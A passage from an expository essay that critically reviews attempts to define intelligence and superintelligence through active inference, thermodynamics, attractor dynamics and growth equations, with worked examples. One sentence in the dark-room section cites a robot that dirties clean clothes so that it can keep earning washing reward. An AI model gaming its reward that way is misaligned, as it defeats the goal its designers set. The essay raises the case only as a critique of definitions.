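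Friston and colleagues illustrate this with someone who feels around a large dark room and works out, from a tail, some legs and a trunk, that it contains an elephant. Six people who report to each other would work this out faster. If each touch triples the odds that it is an elephant, six independent touches multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729. But the six people need a common idea of what a trunk is, and their evidence has to be independent. If five of them only repeat what the first said, the odds just triple. Friston and colleagues therefore want a shared language for AI systems, and argue that a network of these systems would have to protect the diversity of its members.

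This view conflicts with Bostrom's. He denied that the scientific community was a superintelligence, partly because it isn't a single intellect. Whether a network counts as a superintelligence is a choice of definition. The claim that a network is the most likely route to ASI is more substantive, but the elephant example gives it only limited support. The example shows that sharing evidence saves time, but one machine with six hands and a single model would save as much time without needing a shared language.

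### Rocks, thermostats and thresholds

Friston and colleagues say that their account applies to everything "from rocks to rockstars". The inside of a rock, they say, "knows" that its surroundings are below the melting point of rock. But they add that rocks are not agents, so they don't consider everything the theory describes intelligent in the usual sense. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, observe that broad formal definitions of an agent can include thermostats and even soap bubbles. They warn against assuming that a system performs inference just because someone can describe it that way.

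Cells fit the theory better than thermostats do, because they maintain their own boundaries, while a thermostat's have to be maintained by an engineer. But Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, rejects definitions based on adaptation because they would count bacteria as intelligent. The same objection applies to active inference, though it wouldn't be decisive if the theory provided a way to measure how much more intelligent a person is than a bacterium.

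Surprise can't provide a scale for ranking systems with different models, because each system's score depends on its own model. Friston and colleagues call intelligence "inherently perspectival". If a thermostat's model predicts that the room will be in the right range 99% of the time, and it is, the thermostat's average surprise is 0.06 nats per reading. A language model with a perplexity of 8 has an average surprise of 2.08 nats per token. The thermostat scores far better only because its world is so simple.

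The stages classify systems by how they work, not by how much they can do. They do separate a thermostat, which doesn't plan, from a curious animal. But S2 is supposed to correspond to AGI, and Friston and colleagues' table lists proof-of-principle software for S2 as already established. Asking "what will I believe if I do this?" is an advance in planning, but a simulated rat in a maze can do it. A neural network that maps inputs to outputs stays at S0 however many human jobs it can do. Minimising free energy doesn't distinguish these systems either, since Friston and colleagues cite a proof that all standard neural networks do it.

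S4 has no performance threshold, so a network of sympathetic but mediocre machines would seem to qualify. A machine that outperformed every scientist would seem not to qualify if it worked alone.

### The dark room

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in the review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, thinks perception and action have some purpose other than avoiding surprise, because a creature could avoid surprise by finding a dark, silent room and staying there.

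Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, reply that surprise always depends on a model. Under a person's model, people are usually fed and in company, so starving alone in the dark is very surprising, even if the view never changes. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might expect to spend a long time in a dark room. This answers the objection as stated. For example, the lizard that expects sun has a surprise of 1.77 nats every time it feels cold, so a cold, dark room would not suit it, even if the room were perfectly predictable.

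However, the answer works only if experience doesn't change the expectation. A lizard trapped in the shade for a year might learn to expect shade, and then it would have no reason to leave. Schwartenbeck and colleagues avoid this by fixing in advance the priors that represent goals. Evolution could have set these priors in an animal, but somebody has to choose them for a machine, and de Vries's designs normally leave that to the engineer.

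Agents can also learn their own preferences. In *Active inference* (2019), simulated agents started without clear preferences and acquired them from what they encountered. An agent counted as successful if it learned and maintained a consistent set of behaviours, so one that learned to like the dark room would also count.

The dark-room problem also arises in practice. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) found that the usual formula would favour actions with predictable results, and adjusted a scaling parameter to make its agent explore. Chen describes a different kind of dark room, in which a robot rewarded for washing clothes deliberately dirties clean ones so that it can keep washing.

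### How much the prior does

An agent's preferences can reduce how far ahead it needs to plan. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) compares two agents on a grid where the goal is eight steps away. An agent whose preferences cover only the goal has to plan all eight steps to find the best move, while one whose preferences also rank the squares along the way needs to look only four steps ahead. Whoever set the second agent's preferences had already put part of the route into them, so it isn't better at planning.

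A designer can turn any set of rewards into a prior by making each outcome's probability proportional to *e* to the power of its reward. If the only two outcomes have rewards of 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12, and their surprises differ by exactly 2 nats. A machine built to make paperclips could therefore have a model in which the world is full of paperclips, and by making them it would gather evidence for its own existence.

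Friston and colleagues accept much of this. They describe reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference, in which an agent has a precise preference for one outcome, reward, and hardly any for the rest. They see the generality as a strength because an agent can weigh curiosity and many different preferences against each other in one quantity, without a separate rule for exploring. That is a good reason to use active inference as a design method. As a definition of intelligence, though, it requires little more than that an agent make its expectations come true, and some expectations are much easier to fulfil than others, whereas a high Legg-Hutter score at least requires success in many environments.

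The definition also does not easily cover an intelligent program that proves a theorem and then shuts down, because such a program does nothing to preserve itself. One could say that its model predicts it will stop after the proof, but one could explain any behaviour this way, and the definition would then exclude nothing.

### Are the boundaries real?

The definition relies on Markov blankets to determine where each system ends. Critics say researchers use the term for two things. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes one part of a model independent of the rest. In Friston's work, it is also the physical edge of a thing, such as a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues called these Pearl blankets and Friston blankets, and argued that success with the statistical tool is not evidence of where real boundaries are.

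*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) welcomes the distinction but argues that a modelling assumption can be part of an explanation, for instance when the model is about boundaries. *The empire strikes back* (2021) is more critical of it, arguing that both kinds of blanket are the same construct in different mathematical settings, and that one can treat the whole principle as a useful way of modelling without claiming that blankets exist in nature.

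The heating system shows that whether a Markov blanket exists can depend on the modeller. If the thermometer is slightly unreliable and the controller remembers earlier readings, those memories carry information about the room's temperature that the current reading lacks. The current reading and switch position then no longer form a Markov blanket. If the modeller instead counts the full history of readings and switch positions as the blanket, the controller and the room are again conditionally independent, even though the heater hasn't changed. This is awkward for a theory of intelligence, because memory is a basic requirement for an intelligent system.

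Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that published mathematical definitions of the Markov blanket were not equivalent and gave a counterexample to a central result as originally stated. They didn't rule out the general idea, and later versions of the theory state more of their assumptions.

Other critics objected that the matter and edges of flames and organisms keep changing. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that nearly all systems with enough variables have Markov blankets in a "soft" sense that allows some leakage. This answers the objection about flames, but if nearly all such systems have blankets, having one is not a sign of intelligence.

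*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) proposes a method for finding, in data, blankets that move and change membership over time. This method is more promising than arguing from examples. It may still find several nested blankets in one system, such as those of a cell, an organ and a body, and someone would have to decide which is the agent. For an AI system, the candidates might include the trained network, the network with its notes and tools, and the whole data centre.

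### What engineers have built

Active inference can be useful for building agents without defining intelligence. VERSES researchers developed AXIOM, the largest test among the recent projects, to learn simple video games from 10,000 steps of play. According to *AXIOM* (2025), it has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3, two strong deep-learning agents.

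AXIOM had a higher average score than both rivals in six of the ten games, tied with the better one in two, and did worse than both in two. The paper's claim that AXIOM did at least as well as both in every game is therefore not supported by its own table. In Hunt, AXIOM scored 206 against 4 and 6, while in Cross it scored −68 against −48 and −27. The results are still impressive given how little data AXIOM learned from.

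The agent's performance in the games is weaker evidence for the theory. Its designers built in assumptions about objects and how they move, and gave the agent the game's score as its preference. When they removed the term that makes the agent seek information, the average score rose in eight of the ten games, though often by less than the variation between runs. Seeking information can lower the score when an agent has only 10,000 steps in which to use what it learns.

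*Message passing-based inference in an autoregressive active inference agent* (2025) provides more evidence that curiosity helps. It tests the same agent in a simulated robot with expected free energy and with a standard control objective, which isolates the theory's contribution. On average over ten runs, the robot that used expected free energy moved cautiously at first, learned how its body responded, and finished closer to its target.

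In *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments* (2025), an agent that controlled simulated factory machines improved energy efficiency per unit produced by about 10% compared with leaving every machine on all the time, with almost no loss of output. Any reasonable control method should beat that baseline.

*Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that active inference agents often match classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks, though most of these agents rely on a learned world model and explicit planning. None of these results comes close to the general abilities usually meant by AGI. Even counted from the January 2024 version of the ecosystem proposal, the time frames for S2 and S3 ended in January 2025 and January 2026. In March 2026, de Vries, who supports the approach, described the engineering case for active inference as "largely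 unvalidated" because its claimed advantages had appeared only in small experiments.

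## Can intelligence be measured in physical units?

Despite its name, variational free energy is measured in units of information (nats), not energy. But physics connects information with energy, and some researchers have used this connection to look for a measure of intelligence that would apply equally to a brain, a chip and a chemical network. Such a measure would not need a list of tasks or a reference machine.

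### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. For one bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the minimum is

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, or 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nat.

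Erasing a bit releases heat because erasure merges states. When a machine resets a memory cell to 0, the cell ends up in the same state whether it held 0 or 1 before. But the microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so in a closed system different starting states always lead to different final states. The difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must therefore survive outside the cell, in the motions of the surrounding atoms, and moving it there releases heat. Swapping 0 and 1 merges no states, so there is no minimum amount of heat it must release.

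The minimum energy needed to erase a memory cell is *kT* times the cell's entropy in nats. A cell that holds a 1 nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so erasing it takes at least 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, less than half the minimum for a cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. Present computers use far more than the minimum. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average query to a small language model on a data-centre chip used 6,449 joules. At Landauer's limit, that energy could erase about 2 × 10²⁴ bits.

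### Work per nat

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) builds a definition of intelligence on this principle. The agent and its environment are coupled dynamical systems. The next state of each depends on its own current state and on a few variables that the other exposes. These variables form a Markov blanket, as in active inference.

To find how much work the agent causes, Fagan compares what happens when it acts with what would have happened if it had been a passive object that exchanged nothing with its surroundings. In both cases, one adds up all the stored, usable energy that runs down in the part of the world the agent could have affected. The difference is the work caused:

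*W* = *W*ₚ − (Δ*A* − Δ*A*₀)

Here *W*ₚ is the energy the agent puts in, Δ*A* is the change in the environment's stored energy when the agent acts, and Δ*A*₀ is the change when it is passive. Suppose a controller at a leaky dam uses 1 joule to open a gate, and the reservoir loses 10,000 joules of stored energy, 2,000 of which it would have lost through leaks anyway. The controller has caused 1 − (−10,000 + 2,000) = 8,001 joules of work.

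The other quantity, *I*, is the information that the agent irreversibly processes. Fagan defines it by how easily an observer could tell a recording of the agent's internal states from the same recording played backwards. A frictionless pendulum looks the same either way, so its *I* is zero, while a register that keeps resetting to 0 gives the direction away. Intelligence is the ratio

χ = *W* / *I*

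in joules per nat. If the dam controller erases ten random bits, or 6.93 nats, its χ is about 1,150.

### A match in a dry forest

The table shows the formula's results for other cases, assuming that the forest fire burns 1,000 tonnes of wood and releases about 1.8 × 10¹³ joules, and that the match and the sprinkler erase one bit each.

| System | Work caused (joules) | Information (nats) | χ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
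| Dam controller | 8,001 | 6.93 | 1,150 |
| Controller that watches the dam burst by itself | 0 | 6.93 | 0 |
| Match that starts the fire | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 0.69 | 2.6 × 10¹³ |
| Sprinkler that prevents the fire | −1.8 × 10¹³ | 0.69 | −2.6 × 10¹³ |
| Dam controller, almost reversible | 8,001 | 0.00693 | 1.15 million |

Under the passive baseline, the onlooker gets no credit because the dam would have burst anyway. A match dropped into a forest that is already ablaze gets none for the same reason. But a match that starts the fire does get credit, since without it the forest would still be standing. Fagan deliberately gives credit for this kind of leverage, and mentions a single flipped bit that triggers a large automated action. That is reasonable for a skilled operator, but χ doesn't distinguish between such an operator and the match.

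The sprinkler's score is worse because *W* counts energy that is dissipated, so preventing a disaster lowers an agent's score. A perfectly efficient crane that uses 1,000 joules to lift a beam into place has a *W* of zero, because the energy is still stored in the raised beam, while knocking the beam down would score 1,000 joules.

Fagan also defines a goal-directed version of χ, which counts only the work relevant to a goal. Almost none of the forest fire counts if the goal was to warm a tent, but nearly all of it counts if the goal was to clear the land. Fagan describes such goals as "externally specified", so the physics doesn't determine which one applies. For a machine that does mathematics, someone would also have to decide how many joules a correct proof is worth, because writing one out takes about as many joules as writing out nonsense of the same length.

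Describing the match as a single bit is also a choice. A burning match gives off roughly 1,000 joules of heat, which at room temperature corresponds to about 2.4 × 10²³ nats of entropy. If all of that counts as irreversible processing, the match's χ falls from 2.6 × 10¹³ to less than 10⁻¹⁰. Fagan accepts that *I* depends on how finely one describes the agent, and proposes choosing the description that gives the highest χ, together with the highest value of a companion measure based on preserved information. On χ alone, this rule favours the single-bit description, which makes the match appear highly intelligent.

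### Nearly reversible computers

The baseline affects only the work, so it doesn't change the last row of the table. A computer that avoids merging states can do the same calculation with less erasure, and as *I* approaches zero, χ grows without limit. Fagan leaves χ undefined when *I* is exactly zero, arguing that a fully reversible agent couldn't have a lasting effect on the world. But when *I* is just above zero, an engineer could raise χ a thousandfold without changing anything the machine does.

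One of Fagan's simulations has this problem. A network had to remember earlier inputs, and Fagan varied its internal friction. χ divided the network's memory by an information term proportional to friction. Memory stayed nearly constant at low friction, so halving the friction roughly doubled χ. The increase comes almost entirely from dividing by a smaller number, although Fagan presents it as confirming that intelligence is highest in the reversible limit.

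Another simulation compares two circuits that identify the frequency of a signal. One uses oscillators that synchronise with frequencies close to their own. The other uses a *B*-bit digital counter that resets every time the signal crosses zero, and each reset uses at least *B* ln 2 nats. Both circuits were right every time, but the oscillators had a χ about 1,000 times as high. By this standard, a set of tuning forks might be far more intelligent than a laptop at recognising notes, although the laptop can do thousands of other jobs.

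Fagan measured work by memory capacity in one simulation and classification accuracy in the other, not in joules, and says that such substitutes need not agree across systems. Using them loses the main advantage of physical units, because memory per nat in one machine cannot be compared with accuracy per nat in another.

Fagan is more cautious about a third simulation, in which energy spreads across a grid of cells with no agent and no goal. Some patches export a lot of energy for little loss of information. Fagan says this ratio measures "energetic efficiency, not intelligence by itself", and looks for patches that also last and form coherent regions. χ has the same form, so the same caution seems to apply to it.

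A high χ doesn't make a system powerful, either. A machine with a χ of 1 that processes 10¹⁵ nats causes a billion times as much work as one with a χ of 1,000 that processes 1,000 nats. Because of this danger, Fagan proposes separate limits on total work and total information processing.

### Keeping options open

An older physical theory tries to do without goals altogether. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed that intelligent behaviour comes from a force that pushes a system towards states with more possible futures:

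*F* = *T* ∇*S*(*X*, τ)

*S* is the entropy of all the paths the system might take from state *X* during the next τ seconds, and ∇*S* points in the direction in which that entropy rises fastest. *T* has the units of temperature and sets the strength of the force *F*. If *S* is in joules per kelvin and *X* is a position, *F* is in newtons.

For example, suppose a token sits on a row of five squares, with a wall at each end, and must move one square left or right each turn. The table shows its possible paths over two turns, and their entropy if all are equally likely.

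| Starting square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible paths | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 0.69 |

Entropy is highest in the middle, so the force pushes the token away from the walls.

In the best-known demonstration, a pole is hinged to a cart that slides from side to side. Hewitt (2013) explains in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces* that the pole settles upright, where it is normally unstable, because a greater variety of motions is possible from there. In another simulation, a disk uses a second disk to free a third from a tube too narrow for the first to enter. Two disks also pull together to bring an object within reach, though they have learned nothing and receive no reward. *Causal Entropic Forces* describes these results as the spontaneous emergence of tool use and social cooperation.

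The word "spontaneous" is an overstatement, because a real pole doesn't swing itself upright. The software has to use the laws of motion to work out the possible futures and then apply the force, so it is closer to a planning program than to a law of nature. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which applies the idea to groups of animals, accordingly treats the principle as a statement about our knowledge of a system's future path.

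Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objects that if time passes in discrete steps and the random noise is the same everywhere, the entropy of future paths is the same from every starting point. Ten steps that each add 1.42 nats of noise give 14.2 nats wherever the system starts, so there is no gradient and no force. Kappen argues that in continuous time the answer depends on a function that Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't specify, and that the behaviour might come entirely from the walls. On an endless row, for example, the token would have four possible paths from every square, and nothing would push it anywhere. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, also calls the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

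A simpler objection to the theory as a definition of intelligence is that people often give up options to get what they want. Checkmate ends a game of chess, so a player who cared only about having future moves would put off winning. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* instead treats open options as a means to a goal. An agent playing Othello, for instance, would increase its own options and reduce its opponent's because that helps it win.

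Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester (2018), in *Fractal AI*, kept the scanning of possible futures but added a reward, such as the charge left in a robot's battery. Their ideal planner divides its search among futures in proportion to their reward. This fixes the problem with checkmate, but it again requires someone to supply a goal.

### Useful output per joule

Other researchers measure ability separately and then compare it with energy use. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) divides a system's power by its score on an intelligence measure and uses thermodynamics to find a lower bound on this ratio. The ratio depends on the measure used. If a 1,000-watt machine scores 50 on one test and 10 on another, it uses 20 watts per point on the first and 100 on the second.

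Data-centre operators often care about how many tokens per second they get from each watt. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) points out that this is the same as tokens per joule, since a watt is a joule per second. The figure is useful when electricity is scarce, but fluent nonsense raises it as much as correct answers do.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues take correctness into account by dividing average accuracy by average power. They tested more than 20 language models on about a million chat and reasoning questions, using eight kinds of chip. The best combination of model and chip for local use improved 5.3-fold on this measure between 2023 and 2025. Accuracy rose from 23% to 71%, a factor of 3.1, and lower power use contributed the remaining factor of 1.7.

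"Intelligence per watt" is a careful measure of progress in running models on personal computers, as intended, but it would be a poor measure of intelligence. A device that always picks the same answer has an accuracy of about 0.1 on a test with ten options per question. If it runs on a thousandth of a watt, it scores about 100 per watt, while the model Qwen3-32B scored 0.00275 on an Nvidia B200 chip.

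The choice between watts and joules can also change which model ranks higher. Saad-Falcon and colleagues say that rankings stay the same with either unit, but in their tables for the B200, Qwen3-32B beats the smaller Qwen3-8B per watt and loses to it per joule. Their figures imply that both models draw about 253 watts, so Qwen3-32B wins per watt because it is more accurate. But it takes about 47 seconds per question, compared with 26 for Qwen3-8B, so it uses much more energy.

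A phone running the small model Qwen3-4B answered correctly 38% of the time while drawing 9.5 watts. A workstation running the same model answered correctly 44.5% of the time and about ten times as fast, but drew 240 watts. The phone's reported per-watt advantage over workstations is about sevenfold, but dividing accuracy by power for these two devices gives an advantage of more than twentyfold.

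The clearest evidence that accuracy per joule doesn't measure a model's intelligence comes from batching, in which a chip handles many questions at once. When the B200 processed 64 questions together instead of one at a time, accuracy per joule rose about 12-fold for Qwen3-8B and 20-fold for a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, even though the models hadn't changed.

### Intelligence or efficiency?

Physical units measure efficiency, but someone still has to define a good result. Chollet describes intelligence as a kind of efficiency, but his formula compares skill with the information a learner needed to acquire it, which reflects how well the learner generalises. Energy use also depends on the chip, the temperature and the number of users. A machine that outperformed every scientist would fit Bostrom's description of superintelligence even if it were so inefficient that it used a whole power station.

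Energy efficiency affects how much a capable machine can do. At 6,449 joules per question, a billion watts of power for the chips would let copies of Qwen3-8B answer about 155,000 questions a second. With batching, the energy per question falls to 548 joules and the rate rises to 1.8 million questions a second. The same arithmetic would apply to a machine that designed better machines, so energy per task could limit the speed of an intelligence explosion, even though it can't be used to identify the machine that would start one.

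## Is superintelligence a distinct kind of dynamics?

Some researchers have tried to define optimisation, and even superintelligence, by how a system's state changes over time rather than by its energy use or its performance on a list of tasks. Their definitions build on attractors, which are sets of states that a system tends towards from many starting points.

### Systems that recover

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that moves from a wide range of starting states to a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with their materials and a blueprint. If somebody removes a few walls overnight, the builders replace them. The system includes both the builders and the house, so the definition doesn't require deciding where the agent ends and its environment begins.

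A short program that finds the square root of 2 is an especially clear case. It stores an estimate *x* and keeps replacing it with

*x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

Each step moves *x* down the slope of (*x*² − 2)², which is lowest when *x*² = 2. From a starting estimate of 1, the first step gives 1.004, and the program eventually reaches 1.41421. If somebody changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the next step gives 2.916 and the program still ends at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that.

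Flint takes the starting states to be every number the computer can store, but the basin of attraction is smaller. A starting estimate of −1 converges to −1.41421, while an estimate of 100 jumps to about −3,899 and then moves further away with every step. Positive estimates below about 15.8 all reach the right answer.

The definition excludes billiard balls in motion, because moving one changes where they all stop. It excludes a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push. It also excludes a capped bottle of water, because the cap keeps water in but a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back.

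### The ball in the valley

A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley meets the definition, since it gets there from anywhere in the valley and recovers from a push. The wiki page *Defining optimization* lists such attractors as "boring optimization" and says that people care about optimisation because it is unusual, surprising or impressive.

Flint accepts the ball as a weak optimising system. A barrier across the slope would stop it, but a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over, so the ball and robot together can recover from more disturbances than the ball alone. Flint also asks whether a microscopic change could give the system a new target. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory might make it carry the ball uphill, while no comparable change to the ball would make it roll somewhere else. This test distinguishes the robot from the ball, but a digital thermostat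 also passes it, because changing one stored number gives the thermostat a new target temperature.

Richard Ngo, commenting on Flint's essay, would define optimisation by the computation a system does, such as planning towards a goal with abstract concepts. This definition excludes the ball and also evolution, which doesn't plan. Ngo expected it would need broadening.

Another option is to require that the target set be tiny compared with the basin. But their relative size depends on how one describes the states, as another commenter pointed out. A program that only sets a variable to 0 takes 256 possible states to one if the variable has 8 bits. With 64 bits, it takes about 18 billion billion states to one, so it appears to be a far stronger optimiser although it does the same trivial job. The Legg-Hutter score has a similar problem because it depends on a reference machine.

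### Superintelligence as a phase

A more ambitious proposal treats superintelligence as a phase, a distinct form of organisation, much as ice and steam are phases of water. Chae (2026), in *Cognitive Field Theory*, gives the underlying equation, shown here without its random noise:

d*x*/d*t* = −*G*⁻¹∇Φ(*x*) + *R*(*x*)

The state *x* is a list of *N* numbers. Φ is the height of a landscape, and the first term moves the state downhill. The metric *G* makes some directions easier to move in than others. *R* adds motion that going downhill could not produce, such as endless circling.

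A small disturbance to the system can be split into parts called modes, each of which shrinks in proportion to *e*^(−λ*t*), where λ is the mode's relaxation rate. After one unit of time, a mode with λ = 2 has shrunk to 14% of its original size, and one with λ = 0.02 to 98%.

Slow modes can store memories. In a system with a single relaxation rate of 1, less than 0.01% of a disturbance remains after 10 units of time. In a system with many modes, whose rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 10% remains after 10 units and 1% after 100. Chae argues that such gradual forgetting supports long chains of reasoning.

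Chae's criterion for superintelligence uses the slow-mode weight *W*, the share of relaxation rates below a chosen cutoff. *W* must not shrink towards zero as *N* grows, and the whole system must remain stable. A system with a million variables might then have hundreds of thousands of slow modes.

To test the idea, Chae simulated a system with the landscape

Φ(*x*) = (κ/4)(‖*x*‖² − *r*²)²

where ‖*x*‖ is the state's distance from the origin. The landscape is lowest on a shell of radius *r*, and κ sets how strongly it pulls the state there. *R* rotates the state around the shell. With κ and *r* set to 1 and a cutoff of 0.02, *W* was above 0.99 even for moderate *N*. Chae reports that *W* was about 0 without rotation, and concludes that rotation is essential.

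### The criterion applied to its own model

A little algebra shows that the high values of *W* are almost automatic. Suppose that the metric is the same in every direction and the state is on the shell. A small disturbance then changes according to the matrix

−2κ*xx*ᵀ + Ω

where the first term pulls the state back to the shell and Ω is the rotation. The relaxation rates are the real parts of this matrix's eigenvalues with their signs reversed, so they add up to minus the sum of its diagonal entries. A rotation contributes nothing to the diagonal, which leaves

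λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_*N* = 2κ*r*²

This total doesn't depend on *N*. None of the rates can be negative, because rotation leaves the size of a disturbance unchanged and the other term can only shrink it. With κ and *r* equal to 1, the rates add up to 2, so at most 100 of them can be as high as 0.02. As *N* grows, those 100 become a smaller share of all the rates.

| Number of variables | Lowest possible *W* with any rotation | *W* without rotation |
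| --- | --- | --- |
| 960 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |

A large enough shell therefore meets the criterion even though it receives no inputs, performs no tasks and learns nothing. Chae's simulated states stayed close to the shell and the metric was only slightly uneven, so this calculation should approximate the simulations well.

The last column contradicts the claim that rotation is essential. Without rotation, one relaxation rate is 2 and all the others are exactly 0, so *W* is 1 − 1/*N*. Chae's uneven metric changes the value of the one fast rate but not the number of zeros. It isn't clear why Chae found a *W* of about 0, but perhaps the analysis left out rates that were exactly zero.

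Rotation can even remove slow modes from the rates calculated at a single instant, without lengthening or shortening the system's memory. In an example with two variables, the rates are 2 and 0 without rotation. Rotating the state at one radian per unit of time changes them to 1 and 1, so neither mode appears slow. The rotation keeps the state moving, but to an observer turning with it, the rotation disappears and a sideways push lasts forever, just as it would without rotation.

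Chae also reports that the density of relaxation rates near zero grows as λ^α, with α between 0.6 and 1.0, and treats this as evidence of a critical phase. But this density falls to zero as λ does, so the slowest modes are the rarest. By the formula in Chae's general theory, memory would then fade at least as fast as *t*^(−1.6), whereas the theory associates advanced cognition with 1/*t*.

The shell model also shows how much this criterion differs from Flint's definition. A slow mode is a direction in which the system barely recovers from a push. The shell model reliably corrects only its distance from the origin, and in every other direction it behaves like the satellite that stays in its new orbit.

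### Slow modes in language models

Chae also looked for slow modes in three Pythia language models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's developers released copies of the models saved throughout training. Chae examined how a small change in a layer's input affects its output, treating successive layers as steps in time.

Slow modes built up in all three models, which shows that training affects the relaxation rates. However, in the 410-million-parameter model they were most concentrated after only 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, and the rates then spread out again. If this concentration measured intelligence, the model would have been most intelligent near the start of training. Chae's accompanying study, *Infrared Organization and Critical Cognitive Field Formation in Transformer Dynamics* (2026), finds that the distribution of slow rates has an approximately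 scale-free form throughout training, so this form doesn't distinguish a trained model from one that has barely begun training either.

Some slow modes probably come from the architecture, because each layer of these models adds its result to its input. A layer that added nothing would pass on every disturbance unchanged, so all its relaxation rates would be zero and *W* would be 1.

The theory doesn't separate superintelligence from human intelligence very well. Chae puts higher primates, people, large language models and hypothetical superintelligent systems in the same top level, though some may be further into it than others. Yet Chae also proposes that transformers do not generally reach the superintelligent phase.

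Chae could reply that the criterion was never meant to measure performance, since the proposal explicitly defines superintelligence by how a system's internal dynamics are organised, not by its speed, scale or results. But people worry about superintelligence because of what it could do. A machine that outperformed every scientist would matter for that reason even if it had few slow modes, while an idle shell with a million variables would not. Slow modes might be necessary for some kinds of reasoning, but showing this would require evidence from systems that can reason.

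### Probabilities over paths

Goertzel (2020), in *Maximal Algorithmic Caliber and Algorithmic Causal Network Inference*, also looks to physics for general laws of intelligent systems, but considers whole paths through time. He starts from the principle of maximum caliber, which is to choose the probability distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among those that match whatever averages are known.

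For example, suppose a walker takes two steps, each to the left or right, and an average of 1.5 steps are to the right. The walker might always go right first and then choose at random, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Or each step might independently have a 75% chance of going right, which has an entropy of 1.62 bits. Maximum caliber selects the independent steps, because the average gives no reason to treat the first step differently.

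Goertzel combines this with Kohtaro Tadaki's thermodynamics of computer programs, which treats a program's length as its energy. At temperature *T*, a program has weight 2^(−length/*T*). When *T* = 1, this is the weighting used in Solomonoff induction. Lowering *T* favors short programs more strongly: a 5-bit program outweighs an 8-bit one by a factor of 8 at *T* = 1 and by a factor of 64 at *T* = 0.5. Maximal algorithmic caliber applies the path principle to programs, with algorithmic information in place of ordinary entropy. It helps identify which process probably produced a set of observations.

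Goertzel conjectures, without proof, that the best guesses are networks of causes in which each link has a short description. He suggests that intelligent systems should use such networks to model the world and plan their actions. Real systems could only approximate this method, because algorithmic information is uncomputable.

Goertzel concedes that saying an intelligent system follows probable paths "would be just as true for an unintelligent system", since it only restates how physics works. Goertzel therefore adds goals to the definition, so that an intelligent system should choose actions that make the likely paths match, as closely as possible, the paths its goals favour.

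### Adding tasks to the dynamics

Goertzel's concession shows that Chae's criterion lacks any requirement about what a system accomplishes. A condition based only on how a system moves can hold for systems that accomplish nothing, and making the condition more mathematical doesn't fix this. The physical measure χ had a related fault, since it gave a match a high score.

Rohin Shah, in a comment on Flint's essay, suggested a way to add ability to the definition while still basing it on dynamics. A task consists of an environment and a set of target states. An object solves the task if placing it in that environment creates an optimising system for those targets. Its generality depends on how many different tasks it can solve, how quickly it solves them and how much disturbance it can overcome. An AGI is then a program at least as general as a person. The ball in the valley does not come close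 to this level of generality, because it can solve very few tasks.

Shah's version brings back the problem of choosing tasks. Shah restricts them to "interesting" ones, such as building a chair, so someone has to decide which tasks are interesting. Under this version, an accounting program also seems to solve a task, because the program and an accountant together reliably produce correct accounts, even though the accountant does much of the work. Shah suggested requiring the combined system to keep working if the person behaves differently.

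The definition improves on a list of test scores by also testing whether a system can recover from a disturbance. Suppose one robot puts a vase on a shelf by repeating a fixed series of movements, and another does it by watching where the vase is. They get the same score until an examiner moves the vase halfway through, when only the second robot can adjust.

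## What would a singularity be in mathematical terms?

In mathematics, a quantity that grows over time has a singularity if it passes every finite level before some fixed date. A very simple rule of change can produce such growth, even though it contains nothing infinite.

### Growth that becomes infinite

Let *A* be some measure of a system's ability, and suppose that greater ability speeds up further improvement:

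d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

The constant *k* sets the pace and *r* sets the returns. If *A* doubles, the speed of improvement doubles when *r* = 1 and quadruples when *r* = 2. Dividing both sides by *A*^*r* and integrating gives the time needed to reach any level. If *A* starts at 1 and *r* isn't 1, the result is

(1 − *A*^(1−*r*)) / (*r* − 1) = *kt*

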